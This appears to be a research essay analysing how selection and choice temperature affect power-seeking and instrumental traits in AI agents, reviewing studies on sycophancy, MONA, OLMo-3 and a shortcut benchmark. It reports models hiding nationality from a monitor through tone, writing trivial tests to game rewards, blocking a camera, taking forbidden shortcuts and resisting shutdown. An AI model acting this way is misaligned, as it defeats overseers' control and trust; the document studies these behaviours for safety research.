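If a share p of plans have the trait before selection, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where w₁ is the average weight of plans with the trait and w₀ is the average weight of plans without it. Selection multiplies the trait's odds by w₁/w₀. The derivation doesn't depend on how the system selects, so the rule covers best-of-n, voting and tree search.

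Biologists know this as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the version for traits that an individual either has or lacks. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait between parents and offspring, but this term is zero when a system picks a finished plan, because picking a plan doesn't alter it. Critics have called the equation a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is only an identity, but argues that it is useful for separating selection from everything else. The equation yields predictions only when something else determines the weights.

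Best-of-n weights a plan only by how its score ranks under the base policy. If a trait is independent of the score, plans with and without it have the same average weight, so the trait stays equally common at every n. For example, if 5% of the base policy's plans obtain access, and doing so is independent of the score, the best of a million plans would also obtain access 5% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) proved this covariance formula for best-of-n and a similar one for exponential tilting. They applied it to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question in a set containing such beliefs, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the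 questions. As n grew, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

That result would follow almost automatically if the score gap were measured on the same answers used for best-of-n. Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on one model's answers and ran best-of-n on another's, so their experiment shows that the direction of the gap can carry over between models.

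### When access improves the scored outcome

Access may help the agent fix the program, for instance by letting it read error logs. Suppose 5% of sampled plans include access, scores follow a Gaussian distribution, and plans with access score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. Best-of-n then adds about 0.3m to the log-odds of access, where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. With 16 samples, m is 1.77 and the share of selected plans with access rises to 8%. The share reaches 12% with 1,000 samples and only about 18% with a million.

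The effect is small because the score also depends on many other things, such as whether the agent finds the right bug. Plans really do differ in these ways, but the differences affect the choice about access just as fresh Gaussian noise in the scorer would. The winning plan usually scores well for reasons unrelated to access, and most plans that do so don't obtain access.

The table compares this with two other ways in which access could affect the score.

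| Samples (n) | Average score 0.3 standard deviations higher | Same average score, 50% more spread | Higher by any amount, nothing else varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 16 | 8% | 11% | 56% |
| 100 | 10% | 23% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 55% | over 99.99% |

In the last column, the candidates differ only in access, so a plan with access wins whenever the system draws one, however small the instrumental advantage. Candidates are most likely to be this similar when an agent chooses between a few short actions, or when a search compares plans that differ in a single step. Complete plans written from scratch will usually differ in many ways besides access.

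The middle column shows that a trait can become more common without raising the average score. For example, access might lead to an excellent fix in some plans and a broken server in others. Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring plan, so it favours traits that make scores more variable. Shapira and colleagues make a related point about tilting, where a few answers with extremely high scores can make a trait more common even if it lowers the average score. A developer who compares only the average scores of plans with and without access could therefore badly underestimate how much selection will favour access.

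With a pass-or-fail check, the number of samples hardly matters. If 60% of plans with access pass and 50% of the others do, the share with access among passing plans is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 5.9%.

As with a verifier that accepts some wrong answers, drawing more plans doesn't change this share. The ratio of the pass rates determines it, and that ratio can be much larger on hard tasks. If 2% of plans with access pass and only 0.1% of the others do, about half of the passing plans have access. The system would need to draw around 500 plans on average to find one that passes, so extra samples matter mainly because they let it attempt tasks that are nearly impossible without access.

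Small differences in pass rate also compound if selection feeds back into training. Suppose a developer trains the model to imitate its passing plans, then repeats the process with new plans. If plans that involve access always pass 60% of the time and other plans 50%, each round multiplies the odds of access by 1.2. After 20 rounds, the share of plans that involve access has risen from 5% to 67%.

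### When the benefit comes after scoring ends

Now suppose that access doesn't help with the current task but would make the agent more effective next month. If the scorer measures only the current task, and access is unrelated to everything that affects the score, the share of selected samples that obtain access stays at 5% for every n. If obtaining access takes time and lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations, the share falls to 4.2% with 16 samples and 3.7% with 1,000. Selection therefore favors an instrumental advantage only to the extent that it raises the score, so even a large advantage can have no effect on selection.

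But a trait that has no effect on the score can still be correlated with it. For example, if thorough plans fix more bugs and also request more permissions, selecting the best fixes makes permission requests more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the term "hitchhiking" for this. They simulated training on 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. A hidden quality determined how likely each action was to earn a reward, and the trait itself had no effect on the reward. The trait still became more common when the better actions tended to have it, and less common when the worse ones did.

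Soubki and colleagues also looked for this inside a language model. They trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. At the start, five features were positively correlated with correct answers, five negatively, and five almost not at all. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the third ended close to where it began. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving afterwards.

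The changes that the covariance rule predicted at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. But Soubki and colleagues calculated the selection weights from the model's probabilities after the update, so they describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them. The initial correlations correctly indicated the direction of change, which is better evidence that hitchhiking can be anticipated.

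A model can also learn a trait in situations where it raises the score and keep it in situations where it doesn't. In another of their experiments, a small Qwen model answered four-option arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and was rewarded only for being right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every suggestion in a test where all of them were wrong. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it did not learn to follow them. A suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it would not have raised the reward.

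By analogy, an agent trained on tasks where access helps might keep seeking it on tasks where it doesn't help. Best-of-n can't have this effect, because it doesn't change how the model behaves on the next task.

### When the evaluator penalises access

An evaluator can lower the score of any plan that obtains access it doesn't need. In the Gaussian example, a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations cancels the advantage, so the share of selected plans that obtain such access stays at 5% however many plans the system draws. A penalty of one standard deviation leaves these plans with a net disadvantage of 0.7 standard deviations, so their share falls as the system draws more plans, to about 1.3% with 16 samples and 0.4% with 1,000.

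Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops exponential tilting from making a trait more common. It is

(1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × score) among answers with the trait and m₀ is the same average among answers without it. For a plain shift of 0.3 standard deviations, the formula gives 0.3 at every β. If the trait instead increases the spread of scores by 50%, the formula gives 0.625β standard deviations, so the penalty has to grow in proportion to the strength of selection. A penalty that works when the developer selects weakly may then fail when the developer selects strongly.

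A penalty also works only when the evaluator detects access. Suppose it detects access in four fifths of the plans that obtain it and rejects those plans. The other fifth, 1% of all plans, keep the advantage of 0.3. Their share rises to 1.7% with 16 samples and 2.6% with 1,000. The penalty makes access rarer, but the evaluator has missed every case that remains.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve each loan from the rewritten text alone. They biased the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. The model could therefore benefit from revealing nationality in the rewritten text, but a monitor penalised any mention of it.

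After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model incurred almost no penalties but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and this tone affected the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

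The experiment shows that a monitor can miss a rewarded trait, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still encoded nationality through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

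### Outcome scores and approval of each step

Whether a later benefit counts towards the score depends on how many tasks the evaluator scores. Suppose obtaining access reduces the value of the current task by 0.02 and raises the value of every later task by 0.01. If the evaluator scores only the current task, access has a net value of −0.02 and selection disfavours it. If the evaluator adds up the current task and the next five, the net value is +0.03 and selection favours it.

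Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all later rewards in the episode. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has no incentive to influence anything after the current step. The MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step.

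The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if another language model rated the tests valid and correct, regardless of how much they covered, and a second reward if the program passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, because these made the second reward easy to get. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success. The resulting model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. On the loan task, the model trained with MONA didn't use nationality.

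The third task, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to showing an agent acquire something useful for later. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice. Blocking the camera earns no points itself and takes extra moves, so training reinforces it only if moves get credit for rewards several moves ahead. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but with long horizons it blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without any cheating.

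*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network agent from the original project's released data. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes. With perfect approval, it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with trained classifiers that estimated whether a move was part of intended behaviour or cheating. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the lack of cheating may only mean that the agent had learned very little.

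Approval of single steps loses its protective effect if it depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right loan decision from it. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because this helped the copy decide. Farquhar and colleagues recommend basing approval on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, who shouldn't see what happens next.

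The same distinction matters for tree search. A search may compare single steps, but if its value function was trained on final results, each step's score includes an estimate of everything that could follow. If access led to better results in training, the value function will give higher scores to steps that gain access, even when the current search ends long before the access is used. A developer who wants to limit this would have to ask an overseer to judge each step without that estimate. Farquhar and colleagues tested only training, but their argument also applies to selection at inference time, because a step can't be selected for later benefits that don't affect its score.

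Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA, by limiting the evaluator's horizon, will miss good strategies that no overseer would have approved, like the move that astonished experts in a 2016 Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting a flawed reward in a single step. If the overseer considers extra access useful for the task, the overseer's approval will still favour actions that gain it.

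### Reasoning that adds instrumental considerations

Selection can only change the share of plans with access relative to what the base policy proposes, but longer reasoning may change the proposals themselves. A model that answers immediately may not consider that administrator rights would be useful, while one that reasons for several pages may think of this and include getting them in its plan.

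If longer reasoning raises the share of plans with access from 5% to 20%, the selected plans will have access 20% of the time even when the score is unrelated to access. With the advantage of 0.3 standard deviations, the best of 16 plans would have access about 29% of the time. Without longer reasoning, raising the number of samples from 16 to 1,000 only increases the share of selected plans with access from 8% to 12%. A change in what the model proposes can therefore have a larger effect than taking many more samples.

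Some evidence suggests that reasoning can bring up instrumental considerations. Gema and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4 framed its growing reluctance to be switched off as a wish to keep helping users, not as valuing survival for its own sake. That is an instrumental reason in the standard sense, though stating it falls short of proposing a plan to keep the model running.

### Instrumental reasoning during OLMo-3's training

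*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracked instrumental reasoning over the training of one model, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B-Think. In this study, selection happens during training and changes the model itself, so the results don't directly measure the effect of best-of-n or longer reasoning.

OLMo-3's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training. They first trained it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the better of two answers (direct preference optimisation). Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as maths and coding tasks.

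Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 versions the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and strategically appearing aligned. One task is to explain how an AI organising a climate conference would deal with sceptics who might disrupt it, including through steps that people might not notice. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

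| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| Preference optimisation | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental reasoning and three started to. The paper gives slightly different p-values for this decline in different places, but all are 0.03 or lower. The rate also fell in the 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% in the final model.

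The decline is better established than the rise before it. Most of the increase came from preference optimisation, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is only six tasks above the rate at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rates at the neighbouring versions, steps 175 and 275, were 34.2% and 38.2%. The judging was also least reliable at the peak, where GPT-4o and a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on only 55% of responses, compared with 88% for the final model.

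Alparslan and colleagues suggest that grading a model on maths and code gives it little incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. In terms of the covariance rule, the benefits of doing so don't affect the score. That would explain why reinforcement learning didn't steadily increase instrumental reasoning, but not why it fell by more than half, since a trait unrelated to the score should stay equally common. Instrumental reasoning may have been correlated with lower scores, for example if responses that wandered into strategic considerations tended to have wrong answers. Training on maths can also change a model's responses to quite different prompts in ways unrelated to how those responses would have scored.

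The test's limit on response length could also explain the result. Alparslan and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before it answers. If the later versions reasoned for longer, more of their responses may have ended before they reached a plan for GPT-4o to judge. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether the limit affected the result. To test the hitchhiking explanation, researchers would need to compare how often instrumental reasoning appeared in right and wrong answers to the training problems.

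## Does sharper choice turn instrumental reasons into instrumental behaviour?

Most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that keeps running, keeps its options open and holds resources. A strong optimiser acts even on small differences in expected value, so, the argument goes, it will probably try to do all three, whatever its goal. If that is right, anything that lowers a system's choice temperature also makes it more likely to seek power.

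The claim that most goals lead agents to keep their options open rests on counting goals. The most general version of this argument applies to erratic agents as well as decisive ones, so the tendency can't depend on sharp choice alone.

### Counting goals in Pac-Man

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified Pac-Man game. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. An agent gives these three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. An agent that maximises utility goes left in the two orders where death is worth 10, and right in the other four.

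Survival is the best choice for more goals than death is, because it includes two of the three possible outcomes, the apple and the cherry. Whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes that fruit the best outcome. Each goal that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if swaps like these redirect its choices. Suppose a rule favours outcomes in set A over those in set B for some goals. Suppose also that n different swaps turn each of those goals into one for which the rule favours B, without ever producing the same goal twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given utilities, at least n times as many lead the rule to favour B as lead it to favour A. A rule that always goes left regardless of the utilities isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply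 to it.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for agents that don't simply maximise utility: those that minimise it, softmax choosers, satisficers (which pick at random among outcomes that are good enough) and agents that draw k outcomes at random and keep the best. The table shows how often each kind of agent survives. Each column covers two of the six orders, because survival doesn't depend on which fruit is worth more.

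| Decision rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Take the worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 66.7% |
| Softmax, temperature 10 | 49% | 69% | 81% | 66.7% |
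| Softmax, temperature 100 | 65% | 67% | 68% | 66.7% |
| Best of four random outcomes | 20% | 81% | 99% | 66.7% |

Turner and Tadepalli give the figures for the first four rules, and the rest follow from the same utilities.

### Two thirds at every temperature

The averages are all equal because of a symmetry. Each of these rules depends only on the utilities, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps how often the rule picks them. Averaged over all six orders, the rule therefore picks death, the cherry and the apple one third of the time each, whatever the temperature, and the two ways of surviving together get two thirds.

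Lowering the temperature does make the agents differ more. At a temperature of 100, every agent survives between 65% and 68% of the time. At a temperature of 1, agents with four of the six orders almost always survive, and agents with the other two almost never do. Someone who doesn't know an agent's order should expect it to survive with a probability of two thirds at either temperature.

Turner and Tadepalli measure the tendency by counting the orders that make survival more likely than death. By that measure, it is stronger in erratic agents: survival is more likely for all six orders above a temperature of about 10.4, but for only four below it.

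The number of outcomes matters much more than the temperature. If survival led to 500 possible outcomes instead of two, the average would be 500/501, or 99.8%, again at every temperature. The average therefore also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, because counting each small variation in a surviving agent's future as a separate outcome raises it.

The symmetry fails if the agent favours some outcomes regardless of their utility, as a language model's base policy usually does. Suppose the base policy goes for a fruit only 20% of the time. With no selection, the system survives 20% of the time whatever the scorer's goal is. As exponential tilting becomes stronger, the survival rate averaged over the six orders rises towards two thirds. But if the base policy goes for a fruit 95% of the time, stronger tilting lowers the average from 95% towards two thirds. Sharper selection makes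 behaviour depend less on the model's habits and more on the scorer's goal, so it can make option-preserving behaviour either more or less common.

### Choosing a direction instead of a destination

Pac-Man's average chance of survival also depends on temperature if he chooses between left and right instead of among the three outcomes. Suppose he assigns going right the utility of the better fruit, because he will eat that one. Going right is then worse than going left by 5 when death is worth 10, better by 5 when death is worth 5, and better by 10 when death is worth 0. Under the softmax rule, his average chance of survival is 50.8% at a temperature of 100, 58% at a temperature of 10 and 66.7% at a temperature of 1.

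Lower temperature now raises the average, because a completely erratic agent starts from 50% instead of two thirds. Most mistakes keep an agent alive when it picks destinations at random, since most destinations require survival, but not when it picks directions at random.

The same thing happens if power adds a little value for most goals. Suppose an action that gains resources is better by 0.01 for 90% of goals and worse by 0.01 for the other 10%. Averaged over goals, agents take the action 50.2% of the time at β = 1, 68% at β = 100 and 90% at β = 1,000. The original argument is about this case, and here sharper choice does make power-seeking more common, though the average can't exceed 90%, the share of goals that favour the action.

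Whether most goals favour survival depends on what the agent's preferences are about. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down. If its preferences are about where it ends up, most goals favour going down. If they are about the actions themselves, and each action is given a random reward, an agent that takes the best-rewarded action has only a one in five chance of going down. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents with preferences about actions less worrying, but also less useful.

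They also argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable because they can reach more outcomes. DQN, an early algorithm for Atari games, can't learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its reward can't redirect it to another room. Go-Explore explores far better and probably can be redirected. So a more capable system may seek power more, even at the same choice temperature, because it can find more ways to use that power.

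### Why a small reason rarely decides a choice

Let a be the instrumental advantage of an action, and r the net value of everything else that counts for or against it. The log-odds of taking the action are β(a + r). Lowering the temperature raises β, which multiplies a and r by the same factor, so the instrumental advantage gains no weight relative to the other reasons. The system becomes more likely to choose the best option overall, whether or not instrumental reasons favour it.

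At a temperature of zero, the advantage changes the agent's choice only if the action would otherwise have lost narrowly, by less than a. To see how often that happens, suppose that r varies from one decision to another, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An advantage of 0.01 then raises the share of decisions in which the agent takes the action by the following amounts:

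| Inverse temperature (β) | Effect of an advantage of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10 | 2.1 percentage points |
| 100 | 3.9 percentage points |
| No limit | 4.0 percentage points |

Even an exact maximiser takes the action in only 54% of these decisions. Raising β above 100 barely changes how often the action is taken, because differences in the other reasons already determine the choice in nearly every case. If the options were alike in almost every other way, with a standard deviation of 0.001, an exact maximiser would take the action practically every time.

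Selection by a scorer has the same limit, since it favours a trait only to the extent that the trait correlates with higher scores. Longer reasoning may not have this limit, because it can change the agent's view of a and r. This may have happened when Claude Sonnet 4 became more reluctant to be switched off.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more and might fail. He thinks only the second claim is relevant to predicting what an AI system will do.

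Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He assigns the agent a random value for each way the world could turn out. The values are independent, have the same average and are equally likely to fall above or below it. For any two actions with different expected consequences, the agent is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. His agent always maximises expected utility, but the result also holds for a softmax chooser. A gap of Δ in favour of one action is as likely as the same gap in favour of the other, so the probability of choosing either action, averaged over the agent's possible desires, is 50% at every temperature.

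With more actions, or with decisions in several stages, Gallow finds three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action leads to one certain result, its expected utility may be very high or very low, while the expected utility of an action with many possible results tends towards the average. So when there are three or more actions, the certain one is more often the best, and also more often the worst. In his illustration, an agent takes three such actions 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. A completely erratic agent would take each 33% of the time, so sharper choice has a small effect here.

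Another bias is towards preserving the agent's current desires, since an agent with new desires may later choose something it doesn't want now. The last bias is towards actions that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others. If it values the prizes at random, today's prize is the best of the ten only 10% of the time, so a maximiser waits 90% of the time, by the same counting as in Pac-Man.

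Gallow argues that these biases support much less than Bostrom's thesis. For example, a bias towards more choices can work against survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Other things being equal, the bias favours roulette. Gallow also points out that being more likely than the alternatives doesn't make an action likely. In a single decision among three actions, his maximiser takes each one with a probability of at least 25%.

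His model gives the agent desires about means as well as ends. The agent is as likely to dislike interrupting its work to gather resources as to like it. If developers train an agent to care mainly about results, its feelings about means may be weaker than the model assumes, and instrumental advantages would then have more influence. But developers also train agents not to use certain means, which would reduce that influence.

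### Thorstad's objection about degree

Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an argument for catastrophe needs to show how much power agents would pursue. He distinguishes "Goal Realization", the claim that power would help with many goals; "Goal Pursuit", the claim that many agents would pursue power; and "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

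Thorstad illustrates the difference with a bank robbery. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. In the softmax rule, these scruples lower the value of robbing the bank, so a lower temperature makes an agent with adequate scruples safer.

An AI agent might lack adequate scruples, but a defender of the argument has to show that training is likely to go badly wrong. Thorstad accepts that developers can reward the wrong thing and that goals can generalise badly. One agent trained to open chests with keys, for example, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he argues that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand much more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence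 whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The refusal shows that the model understood the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because stated preferences can differ from behaviour.

His criticism of the theorems is stronger. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he points out that they assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Turner and Tadepalli's result concerns all rearrangements of an agent's utilities, but developers try to choose a goal that makes the agent useful and safe, rather than picking one at random. The two-thirds figure therefore predicts behaviour only to the extent that developers fail to control the agent's goal.

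Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their result doesn't prove anyone will build a power-seeking AI, and that it isn't a cause for concern if the system is aligned with human interests. They speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals, most of which would favour power once the agent was capable enough. Their theorem doesn't establish that link between rewards and goals.

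### Tarsney's ranking of options by power

Tarsney defends the thesis more precisely. He counts one situation as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If a situation offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can make any outcome at least slightly more likely than it could in the other situation, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers it.

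In that strongest case, Δ is positive for every goal, and lower temperature makes every agent more likely to choose the powerful option. Gallow objects that defining power as an ability to achieve one's goals that has no downside makes it trivially true that power is valuable. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent who strictly prefers the more powerful situation will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

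But real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that options can't all be ranked by power. Suppose an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it an expected utility of 0.25 instead of 0.11.

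Each of these agents takes its preferred option about 52% or 53% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 100. Sharper choice makes the two agents diverge, and predicting which option a given agent would take requires knowing something about its goals. Tarsney therefore concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive value.

He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every expected-utility maximiser would want such power, unless seeking it requires sacrificing too much or the agent already expects a very good outcome without it. An agent would have much less reason to seek it in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute control.

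Tarsney's thesis predicts most when near-absolute power is within an agent's reach, which is also when the agent least needs a low temperature to seek it. If that power is worth 0.5 more than the alternative, an agent with β = 10 seeks it 99.3% of the time. If the attempt has only a 2% chance of success and no downside, its expected advantage is 0.01, and the same agent tries 52.5% of the time. An agent with β = 1,000 would try almost every time. But if the attempt also carried an expected loss above 0.01, including from the risk of punishment for failing, the agent with β = 1,000 would be less likely to try than the agent with β = 10.

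### Shortcuts in the Instrumental Choices benchmark

These arguments are about idealised agents. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether language models break rules when doing so helps them complete a task. It gave ten models seven tasks in simulated computer systems, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the model could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the model could interfere with the controls that were about to shut down the machine it was working on.

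Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. None of the other six models exceeded 6.5%.

The conditions mattered as much as the choice of model. Except where the table shows otherwise, the rules prohibited a useful shortcut and the official procedure worked.

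| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.9% |
| Monitoring | 2.9% |
| Vague rules | 6.7% |
| Critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but not useful | 0.5% |
| Official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

Making the shortcut necessary for success had by far the largest effect on whether models used it, and they almost never used a permitted shortcut that was useless. Raising the stakes had no effect. The advantage of a shortcut is roughly the value of success times the extra chance of success it brings. When the official procedure was open, models completed 98.9% of tasks, so the shortcut could add very little, and its advantage may have stayed small even at higher stakes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues never combined critical stakes with a blocked procedure, so stakes might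 matter when the shortcut is the only way to succeed.

The models therefore respond to whether a shortcut helps, but the benchmark doesn't show how small an advantage they would act on. Blocking the official procedure raised the log-odds of taking the shortcut by about 2.4. If blocking it increased what the shortcut added to the chance of success from nothing to 100 percentage points, and the log-odds rise in proportion to that advantage, a shortcut that added 10 points would raise the log-odds by roughly 0.24, and the rate from 1.9% to only 2.4%.

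That suggests the models respond only weakly to small advantages, but pooling different models and tasks can make each model look less decisive than it is. Some models may never break a rule, while others may do so once the benefit exceeds a certain amount. To check this, researchers would need to vary the official procedure's chance of success in small steps for each model. The benchmark also used only one set-up per model, so testing the effect of sharper choice would require varying the reasoning budget or the number of samples.

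Most of the shortcuts look like attempts to finish the task, not attempts to gain power for later. Three language models, one of which was also among the ten tested, audited the 86 cases and classified 83 as involving a shortcut aimed at the task. In 74 of these, the tested model had tried the official procedure first. When the cloud-credit team was still 500 credits short and the official procedure was blocked, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 instead reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

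In a follow-up, the researchers retested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules cut this to 4 of 18, as did stating the specific rule in the prompt or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. If these rates reflect random variation around a single balance of reasons in each condition, a lower choice temperature would make the shortcut more common without the reminder and less common with it.
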